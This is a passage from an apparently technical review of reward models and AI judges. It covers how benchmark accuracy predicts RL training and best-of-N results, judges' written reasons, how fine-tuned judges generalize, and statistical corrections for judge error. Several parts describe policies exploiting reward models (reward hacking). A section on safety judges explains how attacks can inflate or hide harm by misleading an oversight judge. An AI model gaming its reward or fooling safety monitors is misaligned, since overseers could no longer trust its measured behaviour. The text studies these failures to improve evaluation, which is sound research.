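If every gap between scores is equally small, multiplying all the scores by a constant solves the problem, since it can turn a gap of 0.01 into 0.8. It doesn't help when the reward model gives terrible answers very low scores but hardly separates the decent answers that the policy writes. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same scale, so the differences in variance that they report come from this weak separation. GRPO in its usual form rescales the scores separately for each prompt, which would restore the push in the example but also magnify any random error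 in the scores. The theorems don't cover this step, though the researchers say that their conclusions also held in trials with GRPO.

For their first experiment, they trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the truth. They built five reward models from different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers by other models. They made a sixth by flattening the true scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the six, with the truth itself for comparison:

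| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on other models' answers only | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True scores, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training with some imperfect reward models improved the policy faster than training with the true scores. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models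 and sometimes fell.

The negative correlations are weaker evidence against accuracy than they appear. The published rank correlations are consistent with a calculation on six reward models, including the artificially flattened one. Among the other five, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rank the reward models identically, so the experiment can't show which of the two made them more effective for training. It does show that training with a flattened reward model is slow, and that accuracy on other models' answers can be a poor predictor of how well a reward model works for training.

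A second experiment used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65 to 91, and several starting policies. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. The one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy, and the rewards it assigned rose most during training. The true quality of the outputs didn't rise to match, because the reward model was too inaccurate. So neither variance nor accuracy is enough on its own to identify the best reward model.

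*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tries to improve the accuracy measure by giving more weight to errors that harm training. An invented example shows why some errors might help. A policy writes a poor answer 45% of the time, a fair one 45% and an excellent one 10%, and their true scores are 0, 0.6 and 1. With the true scores, training pushes the policy toward the fair answer with a strength of 0.10 and toward the excellent one with a strength of 0.06, so the policy may spend a long time writing fair answers. If the reward model wrongly scores the fair answer 0, the push toward the excellent answer rises to 0.09 and the fair one becomes less probable. Average quality rises more slowly at first, but the policy moves directly toward the best answer. For models from three families, the weighted measures usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation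 was sometimes weak.

### Why best-of-N is easier to predict

In best-of-N selection, only the order of the scores matters. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best answer, whether that answer scores 0.01 or 0.8 higher than the next. The answers also don't change in response to the scores, as they do in training. Benchmark accuracy should therefore predict best-of-N results better than training results, and *RewardBench 2* found a large difference in how well it predicts the two.

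For best-of-N, the model Tulu 3 8B wrote 16 answers to each question from seven tests, including maths, coding and factual questions, and each of 113 reward models chose among them. The average score of the answers a reward model chose correlated at 0.87 with its benchmark score. The reward models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise such a correlation, but there were far more of them than in any of the training studies.

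For training, the researchers ran PPO on the same Tulu model with 17 reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with very low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. These policies roughly matched a version of Tulu trained with DPO, which scored 60.3.

Some reward models with high benchmark scores barely improved the policy. They were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was built on Tulu, although both came from the same original Llama model. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on prompts from a different collection than the PPO prompts. The researchers conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

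The mismatch fits the theorem that different policies need different reward models. It could equally mean that the reward model was less accurate on the policy's unfamiliar answers. To find out, a developer would need to measure both accuracy and variance on those answers. The plateau may also be partly due to how the researchers scored each run. They reported the best version of the policy saved during training, so a reward model that the policy later learned to exploit would look as good as one that it didn't. A developer without a reliable measure of quality can't identify that version.

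Many claims that a benchmark predicts practical results rest on best-of-N results alone. *ToolRM* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 across 11 reward models between scores on its software tool-use benchmark and best-of-32 results. In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) check their benchmark for counselling conversations in the same way. Neither result shows that the benchmark would identify a good reward model for training.

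A high correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-N results shows that reward models with higher scores tend to choose better answers, but even the best of them may capture little of the possible gain, like the judge in Landesberg's test. Landesberg recommends that anyone who uses a judge for selection report how well it orders answers to the same prompt, how often it gives ties, and how much of the possible gain it recovers. The same figures are useful for policy-gradient training, where a tie provides no signal favoring either answer.

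One study did find a benchmark that predicted the results of reinforcement learning. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train a Tulu model with GRPO. Accuracy on CARE, the study's own benchmark of cultural knowledge, accounted for more than 60% of the variation in results (a correlation of at least 0.77), compared with less than 10% for M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also reports that its benchmark of individual users' preferences predicts best-of-N and PPO results better than earlier benchmarks do.

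Researchers who propose a new benchmark stand to benefit from such findings. Ma and colleagues also graded the trained policies by the same personal criteria they used to build the benchmark, which gives it an advantage over benchmarks built for other purposes. Even so, a benchmark built for a developer's specific aim is likely to predict better than a general one.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

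Some newer reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. It used each one to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, and the rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy kept improving on tests of maths, coding and chat when trained with Qwen3-14B, but its results collapsed when trained with RRM-32B.

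The researchers looked for the cause in the judges' written reasons. In one example, a user froze during a presentation and feels terrible. The better reply is sympathetic, and the other is clinical. A judge picks the sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. An ordinary benchmark gives this verdict full credit, but a policy trained with such a judge may learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

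Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's reasons matched it. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with comments, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's came with reasons that failed this check. The researchers then calculated a stricter score, the share of pairs where both the verdict and the reasons were right.

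They also trained four judges of their own. Two learned from a reward for correct verdicts ("verdict-trained" in the table), and two from a reward that also required matching reasons ("reason-trained"). The last column shows the average result of the policy trained with each judge, which was 53.9 before training:

| Judge | Right verdict, HelpSteer3 | Right verdict and reasons, HelpSteer3 | Policy after training |
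|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Verdict-trained 8B | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Reason-trained 8B | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Verdict-trained 14B | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Reason-trained 14B | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 30.6% | Collapsed |

Training an 8B judge to give correct verdicts raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy trained with this judge was slightly worse than the one trained with the original judge.

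Across the seven judges, the stricter score predicted the policy's results far better than accuracy did. The lower half of this table, calculated from the published scores, leaves out RRM-32B. "PPE" is the preference set from *Preference Proxy Evaluations*:

| Correlation with the policy's results | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, seven judges | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
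| Verdict and reasons, seven judges | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Verdict, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Verdict and reasons, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Most of the difference between the two measures comes from one failed run. Without it, the stricter score still does better on all three benchmarks, but six judges are too few to show that the remaining difference isn't due to chance. Four of the seven judges are also the researchers' own, and two of those were trained with a reward very similar to the stricter score.

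The collapse is still important evidence, because a developer who relied on benchmark accuracy would have had no warning of it. It is less clear whether bad reasons caused the collapse, because a judge's written reasons don't always reflect what decided its verdict. GPT-4, for example, gave the same explanation for opposite verdicts. The stricter score may also predict better just because it is harder to earn by luck. A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time but will rarely name the right reason.

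Gemini 3 Pro's double role raises another doubt, because a judge could score well by reasoning like Gemini. On 53 verdicts that people also checked, Gemini's decisions about the judge's reasons closely matched theirs (an F1 of 0.90). However, they compared those reasons with the same reference explanations, so the check doesn't show that the explanations were right.

### Whether safety judges stay accurate on unfamiliar outputs

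Developers test a judge used for oversight on a standard set of harmful and harmless outputs, then rely on it to catch harmful outputs from new models and new attacks. An attacker who keeps trying until something passes will find the judge's weak spots, much as a policy does in training.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how safety judges perform when the attack, the model under attack or the kind of harmful request changes. It concludes that AI judges do not reliably measure how well models resist attacks. It also notes that a new attack may seem stronger than older ones only because it is better at misleading the judge.

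Suppose an old and a new attack each produce harmful output in 20 of 100 attempts, and the judge flags 18 of those 20 for each attack. The judge also flags 4 of the old attack's 80 harmless outputs, which gives a measured success rate of 22%. The new attack's 80 harmless outputs sound dangerous but contain nothing useful, and the judge flags 32 of them. Its measured success rate is therefore 50%, although it is no more dangerous than the old attack. If an attack instead disguised harmful content so that the judge missed it, a vulnerable model would look safe.

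Accuracy also seems to depend on the kind of harm. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, judges are generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harm such as violence. A judge's score on a benchmark of mostly violent content could therefore be misleading if the judge will check a bank's chatbot. But the study measured how consistent judges were with themselves and with one another, without gold labels, so its results give reason to doubt verdicts on financial advice but don't show how many are wrong.

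The evidence on oversight is much thinner than the evidence on training. Several training studies measured a reward model's benchmark accuracy, used the model to train a policy and then tested the policy. Neither of the two safety studies compares the benchmark scores of a set of judges with the share of harmful outputs those judges catch in a working product. Judges are probably less accurate on unfamiliar attacks, but there is no good estimate of how much less, or of whether the judges with the best benchmark scores would still be the best.

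### What kind of study would settle the matter

The training studies disagree partly because they are small. With 17 reward models, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.79, so benchmark accuracy could be a nearly useless predictor or a very useful one. With 60 models, the interval narrows to about 0.28 to 0.67.

A convincing study would therefore need about 60 reward models from many developers, chosen without regard to their benchmark scores. Researchers would use each one to train at least three policies from different model families, and run each combination twice to measure the effect of chance. These 360 training runs would be expensive but possible with policies of around 8 billion parameters. Researchers would also have to repeat a few runs with much larger policies to see whether the results carry over.

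Before training, the researchers would measure each reward model's accuracy on standard benchmarks and on the policy's own answers, its reward variance, and the quality of its reasons if it gives any. They would keep training after answer quality peaks, so that reward hacking has time to appear. People would then compare the trained policies' answers to open-ended questions without knowing which reward model was used for each, and programs would check the maths and coding answers. Ideally, the researchers would not have created any of the benchmarks being compared, and would publish their analysis plan in advance.

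Developers could keep choosing reward models from public leaderboards if standard accuracy predicted the results about as well as the measurements on the policy's own answers did. Otherwise, they would have to test each candidate on answers from the policy they intend to train.

To test whether benchmark accuracy predicts usefulness for oversight, researchers could score about 20 judges on standard safety benchmarks, then test them on attacks and models that appeared later. Experts would label the new outputs without seeing the judges' verdicts. The labelled outputs would need to include at least 50 truly harmful ones for each kind of attack, and the experts would also need to check a sample of the outputs that every judge had passed as safe.

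## Whether fine-tuned judges stay accurate on new tasks

Many developers can't afford to grade every answer with a frontier model, so they train a smaller open model to do it. The published scores of these fine-tuned judges often come from test sets that closely resemble their training data. A developer who wants to use one for a new task needs to know how much accuracy it will lose.

### How and why developers fine-tune a judge

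A fine-tuned judge learns from verdicts given by people or a stronger model. The developer puts every example into a fixed format, such as two answers followed by two scores, and trains an open model to produce the verdict and sometimes an explanation.

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) fine-tuned judges on a large scale in *JudgeLM*. They collected 105,000 questions, drew pairs of answers mostly from 11 open models, and had GPT-4 score each pair and write reasons for its scores, which cost about $4,000. They used 100,000 of the questions to train versions of Vicuna, an open chat model, with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters.

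Fine-tuned judges can be cheap to run. The smallest JudgeLM judged 5,000 pairs of answers in three minutes on eight graphics processors when it left out its reasons. An organization can also run a fine-tuned judge on its own computers, which helps keep its data private. A downloaded judge stays the same, whereas a company that sells access to a model can change or withdraw it, and researchers then can't repeat their measurements.

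### Results on the judges' own test sets

The largest version of JudgeLM gave the same verdict as GPT-4 on 89% of pairs in JudgeLM's own test set, and the smallest did so on 81%. Zhu and colleagues say that their judge agrees with GPT-4 more often than people agree with each other, which was at most 82% of the time on MT-Bench. The comparison is misleading because JudgeLM was trained on 100,000 of GPT-4's verdicts, while MT-Bench voters were not trained to predict one another's votes.

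*Prometheus* (2023) trained a judge on thousands of scoring guides so that users could supply their own criteria. In *Prometheus 2* (2024), Kim, Suk and colleagues extended this to comparisons. They trained one copy of a model to score single answers from 1 to 5 and another to choose between two answers, then merged the two copies' weights. With their larger base model, Mixtral, the merged judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.63 for a model trained on scoring alone and 0.60 for one trained on both formats.

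The table compares the larger Prometheus 2 with Mixtral before training and with GPT-4:

| Test set | Labels from | Mixtral | Prometheus 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Bench (its own) | AI models | 84.0% | 90.7% | 85.5% |
| HHH Alignment | People | 77.4% | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J Eval | People | 73.5% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench, ties excluded | People | 71.4% | 72.0% | 79.9% |

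Prometheus 2 beat GPT-4, the model it was meant to replace, by five points on its own test set but trailed it by three to eight points on the others. It also beat Mixtral, the model it was fine-tuned from, on all four sets, although the gain on MT-Bench was less than a point.

### Four judges on one another's tests

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, ran four fine-tuned judges on each other's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM, which learned from GPT-3.5's verdicts, compare two answers. Prometheus scores single answers, and Auto-J, which learned from human preferences, does both. The last column gives the correlation with the gold scores, and the others give the share of matching verdicts:

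| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82% | 68% | 45% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66% | 69% | 40% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 78% | 72% | 54% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B | 25% | 29% | 16% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 76% | 57% | 0.74 |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 on its own test, but it did worse at choosing between two answers than random guessing among A, B and a tie. When the researchers had it score each answer separately and then compared the scores, its three results rose to 54%, 45% and 48%, so much of its failure came from the unfamiliar format. New data in a familiar format hurt accuracy less. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM, and Auto-J beat PandaLM.

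All four judges had trained on single exchanges. They scored between 49% and 55% on MT-Bench's two-part conversations, compared with 67% for GPT-4. On the LLMBar pairs in which the worse answer looks better, they scored between 17% and 47%, meaning they usually preferred the worse answer. GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77% on those pairs.

The judges also did poorly with specific criteria. When the task was to spot invented facts in answers to questions, Auto-J was right 58% of the time, Prometheus 48% and GPT-4 73%. Auto-J and Prometheus scored almost the same with their original, general instructions (60% and 49%), and Huang and colleagues conclude that the two judges had lost the ability to follow instructions. That conclusion is too strong for Auto-J, which scored 87% on pairs that tested safety when its instructions were about safety and 72% when they were general.

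Changing the prompt didn't help either. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual output format even when prompted to give an explanation before the verdict. Adding worked examples cut JudgeLM's score on PandaLM's test from 68% to 41%, but it also cut GPT-4's from 76% to 65%, so fine-tuning can't account for all of JudgeLM's drop.

### Whether fine-tuning turns a judge into a classifier

Huang and colleagues argue that these failures occur because a fine-tuned judge becomes a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories and doesn't use instructions. To test this, they trained three models on JudgeLM's data: Vicuna, writing out its verdicts as usual; Vicuna with its text output replaced by a simple classifying layer; and DeBERTa, a classifier about 20 times smaller. The models scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% respectively on JudgeLM's test, and their verdicts matched one another's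 much more closely than GPT-4's.

This shows that a model can do well on JudgeLM's test without the general abilities of a large language model, so a high score there is poor evidence of general judging ability. It doesn't show that fine-tuning destroyed those abilities, because the researchers compared the four judges with GPT-4, a much stronger model, and not with their own base models. A small model from 2023 might have failed on LLMBar even without fine-tuning. Before it was fine-tuned as a judge, Vicuna 13B failed to produce a pair of scores for 77% of the questions in JudgeLM's test.

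Zhu and colleagues ran a cleaner test of one change in format, using small versions of JudgeLM that differed only in whether their training examples included a reference answer:

| Training examples | Agreement with GPT-4, no reference in the test | Agreement with GPT-4, reference in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Without references | 75.9% | 73.1% |
| With references | 75.7% | 80.2% |
| A mixture | 76.9% | 80.4% |

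The judge trained without references was seven points worse at using them. Training on a mixture removed the problem, which suggests that some failures come from narrow training data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

### Judges that learn to reason

Since 2025, many developers have trained judges by reinforcement learning. The judge writes its own reasoning about each training example, rather than copying a teacher's explanation, and receives a reward when its verdict matches the gold label. *JudgeLRM* (2025) was an early example. *J4R* (2025) notes that *JudgeLRM* was tested on only two benchmarks, neither focused on reasoning, and that judges trained this way still change their verdicts on hard pairs when the order of the answers changes. *J1* (2025) reports that its judge, trained only on synthetic pairs, beat judges trained by imitation and also DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model trained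 on far more data. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) emphasizes variety in training, arguing that many judges generalize poorly because their developers trained them for specific prompts.

Developers made most of these claims about their own judges. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, also promote a judge of their own, but they ran many others on the same four benchmarks. The table shows results on three of them:

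| Judge | Kind | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | Fine-tuned judge | 90.5% | 65.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General model | 84.5% | 63.1% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | General reasoning model | 89.9% | 67.1% | 85.2% |
| JudgeLRM 7B | Judge trained by reinforcement learning | 76.3% | 55.8% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General model | 78.8% | 57.7% | 65.7% |
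| JudgePanel 14B | Judge trained by reinforcement learning | 91.3% | 74.5% | 87.5% |

Skywork-Critic led Llama by six points on RewardBench but by only three on JudgeBench and one on RM-Bench. The smaller leads are consistent with what *CompassJudger-2* warns, that many judges are overfitted to RewardBench. JudgeLRM, which was trained with reinforcement learning, was no better overall than a general model of the same size, so this kind of training doesn't guarantee that a judge will generalize.

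JudgePanel did best. Qian and colleagues had several models discuss pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and kept about 8,500 discussions that reached the same verdict as the human label. They trained Qwen3-14B to write such discussions by itself, then improved it with reinforcement learning. None of the training questions appear in the benchmarks. But the main comparison leaves out the original Qwen3-14B, so it doesn't show how much of JudgePanel's lead comes from a better base model. JudgePanel's 74.5% on JudgeBench is also about 20 points below the best general models of 2026.

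The researchers also trained separate versions on 200 to 500 examples from datasets related to each benchmark. Scores rose to 93.3%, 77.9% and 90.0%, but they measure how well the judge adapts to a task rather than how well it handles an unfamiliar one.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also tested judges on sources they had trained on, by splitting pairs from each of 17 sources into training and test sets. Fine-tuning four models on the full training set raised their accuracy by 1.6 to 9.2 points. With only 256 labels per source, the change ranged from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 1.9. Fine-tuning on a small dataset may thus fail to help even on familiar sources.

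*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the two training methods more directly, on judges of images. The test benchmark, MJ-Bench, was not in either judge's training data, and its comparisons were in a format new to both. The judge trained by imitation did badly, while the one trained by reinforcement learning scored 82% on safety and 61% on whether an image matched its description. This is good evidence that learning to reason can help with a new format, but it comes from one benchmark.

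### Newer models' answers and new questions

A judge's training data also becomes outdated, because new models write different answers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using competition maths problems. They divided the models that wrote the answers into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a strong group of mostly newer or larger models, which solved 42% to 50%. Judges compared a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, and got credit only if they picked the correct one in both orders of presentation.

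The researchers trained some judges on the weak group's answers and others on the strong group's. These are the results for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, trained by DPO:

| Judge | Weak group's answers, new questions | Strong group's answers, new questions | Strong group's answers, training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8% | 38.0% | 37.7% |
| Trained on the weak group | 68.6% | 65.4% | 72.2% |
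| Trained on the strong group | 66.3% | 69.7% | 79.1% |

Singh and colleagues emphasize that judges trained on weak models' answers always did worse on strong models' answers, but the untrained models did worse on them too. Across three base models and three training methods, the average drop, calculated from the published scores, was 3.6 points for the trained judges and 3.5 for the untrained models. The strong models' answers therefore seem to be harder to judge in general, though the comparison is rough because the untrained models scored close to guessing (25%).

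Comparing trained judges on the same answers shows the effect of old training data more clearly. On the strong group's answers to new questions, judges trained on that group scored 4.1 points higher on average than judges trained on the old data. Further training of an old judge helped less than the paper suggests. It raised the Mistral judge's score only from 65.4% to 66.1%, compared with 69.7% for a Mistral judge trained on the strong group from the start.

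Accuracy fell more on new questions. The Mistral judge trained on the strong group scored nine points lower on new questions than on new answers to its training questions. Before training, the model had scored equally well on both sets, so the judge had probably learned something specific to the training questions, perhaps their solutions. Even so, it was 32 points more accurate on new questions than the untrained model. All the questions came from the same collection, though, and the strongest models in the study solved only half of them, so the results don't show how such a judge would handle a frontier model's answers.

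### How to test generalization

A sound test changes only one thing from the judge's training data at a time. If the task, the format and the model writing the answers all change together, a tester can't tell which change caused a drop in accuracy.

| Held out | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Train on chat and summaries, test on code |
| Format | Train on pairs, test on scores from 1 to 10 |
| Criterion | Train on helpfulness, test on factual accuracy |
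| Answer-writing model | Train on older models' answers, test on a new model's |

*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) applies this method to a system that learns which AI judges to trust for each item. The researchers left out one data source at a time, trained the system on the rest and tested it on the source they had left out. The system did well on three sources but less well on SummEval. An average over all the sources could have hidden this weakness.

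For each held-out item set, the tester needs three scores: the base model's before training, the judge's after training without the held-out kind of data, and the judge's after training on an equal amount of data that includes it. In the Mistral example, the scores on the strong group's answers are 38.0%, 65.4% and 69.7%. Training without that group's answers therefore gave the judge 27 of the 32 points it gained when they were included. The tester needs the base model's score to avoid blaming fine-tuning when the task is hard, and the third score to measure how much adding the held-out kind of data would help.

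To test whether a judge follows the criteria it is given, a developer can have it compare the same two answers under different instructions. If one answer is accurate but brief and the other is detailed but contains an error, the judge should choose the first when asked which is more accurate and the second when asked which is more detailed. A judge that has stopped following instructions will choose the same answer both times.

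### What remains disputed

Researchers still disagree about whether fine-tuning itself makes judges rigid. Kim and colleagues concede that open models trained on one or two formats lose the flexibility to use others. Supporters of reinforcement learning argue that a judge trained to reason learns the criteria as well as the format. The evidence for this is promising but limited, because newer judges also have better base models and more varied training data. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train the same base model on the same examples by both methods, then test both judges on several held-out tasks and formats.

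A developer can use a fine-tuned judge only where it is confident and send the other items to a stronger model. Huang and colleagues estimated confidence from how strongly the judge favoured particular words as it wrote its verdict, compared with its base model, and sent the less confident half of the items to GPT-4. With JudgeLM as the judge, this raised accuracy on safety pairs, which JudgeLM had not been trained on, from 83% to 96%. GPT-4 alone reached 99%, at about twice the cost. The method works only if the judge's confidence falls on unfamiliar items, so the developer should check a sample of the confident verdicts on each new task.

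## How many human labels are still needed

A developer needs human labels to check a judge on a new task, and can use the same labels to correct the judge's results. The practical question is how much of the labelling the judge can replace.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Suppose a system gets half of its answers right, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge passes 450 of the 500 correct ones and 150 of the 500 wrong ones, so the developer reports a score of 60%. The error depends on how often the system is right. With this judge, a system that is right 20% of the time scores 42%, one that is right 75% of the time scores 75%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%.

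If $\theta$ is the true share of good answers, the judge passes a share of

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \cdot \theta + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the example, the formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6 = 50%, which is the true value. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

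The developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a set of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. These estimates are uncertain too, so Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include that uncertainty in the variance of the corrected score:

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

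Here $n$ is the number of verdicts on the test set, $q_1$ is the sensitivity, $q_0$ is the specificity, and $J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$ is Youden's J. The calibration set contains $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad outputs.

With 1,000 judge verdicts and a calibration set of 100 good and 100 bad outputs, the corrected 95% interval is 50% plus or minus 10 points. An interval based on the verdicts alone would be 60% plus or minus 3 points, which is narrower but excludes the true score. Unlimited verdicts would narrow the corrected interval only to plus or minus 9 points. Human labels on 200 randomly drawn answers, with no judge, would give an interval of plus or minus 7 points.

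This correction beats using the same number of human labels alone only if the judge is quite accurate. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, even for a system that is right half the time. At 0.9, the correction is better for systems that are right between 17% and 83% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges against Chatbot Arena votes, and none was accurate enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. Some of the shortfall may come from noise in the votes. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

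The choice of outputs to label also matters. For a system that is right only 20% of the time, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the judge's specificity. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, labeling 180 bad and 20 good outputs would give an interval of plus or minus 10 points, compared with 12 points for 100 of each.

### When error rates differ between systems

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the calibration set and on the system under test. Suppose a developer calibrates the judge on an older system, and the new system's wrong answers are more polished, so the judge rejects only half of them (a specificity of 0.5). If the new system is right half the time, the judge passes 70% of its answers, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives 67% rather than 50%.

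Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also includes a version that lets the judge's accuracy vary across groups of outputs. Both approaches help only if the developer chooses groups that capture the differences in the judge's accuracy.

Adjusting for a suspected bias without checking human labels can make a judge worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that on SummEval, the set of rated summaries, length correlated with the human score at 0.79. Removing the judge's preference for length therefore made it worse at finding the best summaries.

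### Prediction-powered inference

A developer can avoid assumptions about error rates by labelling a random sample of the system's own outputs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this method for machine predictions in fields such as astronomy and ecology. Its confidence intervals are valid however the predictions are made. With an AI judge, it works like this:

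1. Run the judge on a large number of unlabelled outputs, $N$, and calculate the average verdict, counting a pass as 1 and a rejection as 0.
2. Draw another $n$ outputs at random from the same source, and have both people and the judge label them.
3. For each output in this sample, subtract the judge's verdict from the human label, and average the differences.
4. Add this average difference to the average verdict from the first step.

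$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \text{judge} \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (\text{human} - \text{judge})$$

Suppose the judge passes 60% of 10,000 unlabelled outputs. In a labelled sample of 200, people pass 106 outputs (53%). The judge passes 95 of those 106 and 29 of the 94 that people reject, for a total of 124 (62%). The judge's pass rate in the sample is 9 points higher than the human rate, so the estimated human pass rate for the unlabelled outputs is 60 − 9 = 51%.

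The method uses the judge's scores to correct for chance differences between the labelled sample and the other outputs. The judge passed 62% of the sample but only 60% of the other outputs, which suggests that the sample had a slightly higher share of good outputs. The method therefore lowers the human pass rate of 53% by two points, giving an estimate of 51%.

An inaccurate judge is a poor guide to that luck, and taking off the full two points can add more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight $\lambda$, which the program estimates from the data:

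$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar j_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar j_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average human label and $\bar j$ the average verdict. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight in the example is about 0.61. The table compares the methods on the same data:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
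| 10,000 verdicts, no correction | 60.0% | ± 1.0 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 53.0% | ± 6.9 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 49.6% | ± 9.5 |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | 51.0% | ± 6.1 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 51.8% | ± 5.5 |

With the best weight and many verdicts, $n$ labels do the work of about

$$\frac{n}{1 - r^2}$$

labels without a judge, where $r$ is the correlation between verdicts and human labels on this system's outputs. The judge accounts for a share $r^2$ of the variance in the human labels, so people's labels have to settle only the rest. In the example, $r$ is 0.60, and the 200 labels are worth about 312. A correlation of 0.7 makes each label worth about two, which roughly halves the number needed. At 0.5 each label is worth 1.3, and at 0.9 it is worth 5.3.

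High agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee a high correlation with them. If 90% of outputs are good and a judge passes 90% of all outputs at random, its raw agreement is 82% and its pass rate matches the true share of good outputs. But its correlation with the human labels is 0, so using it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

The main requirement is that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the ones the developer wants to score. Suppose they come from an older system that is right 75% of the time, and the judge has the sensitivity (0.9) and specificity (0.7) from the first example. The judge's two kinds of error cancel out on that system, so the average difference between its labels and the human labels is zero. If a new system is right half the time, the judge would give it a score of 60%, and the correction would leave that score unchanged. Correcting for sensitivity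 and specificity would give the true 50% if the judge's error rates were the same on both systems.

### The limit for judges no better than the system

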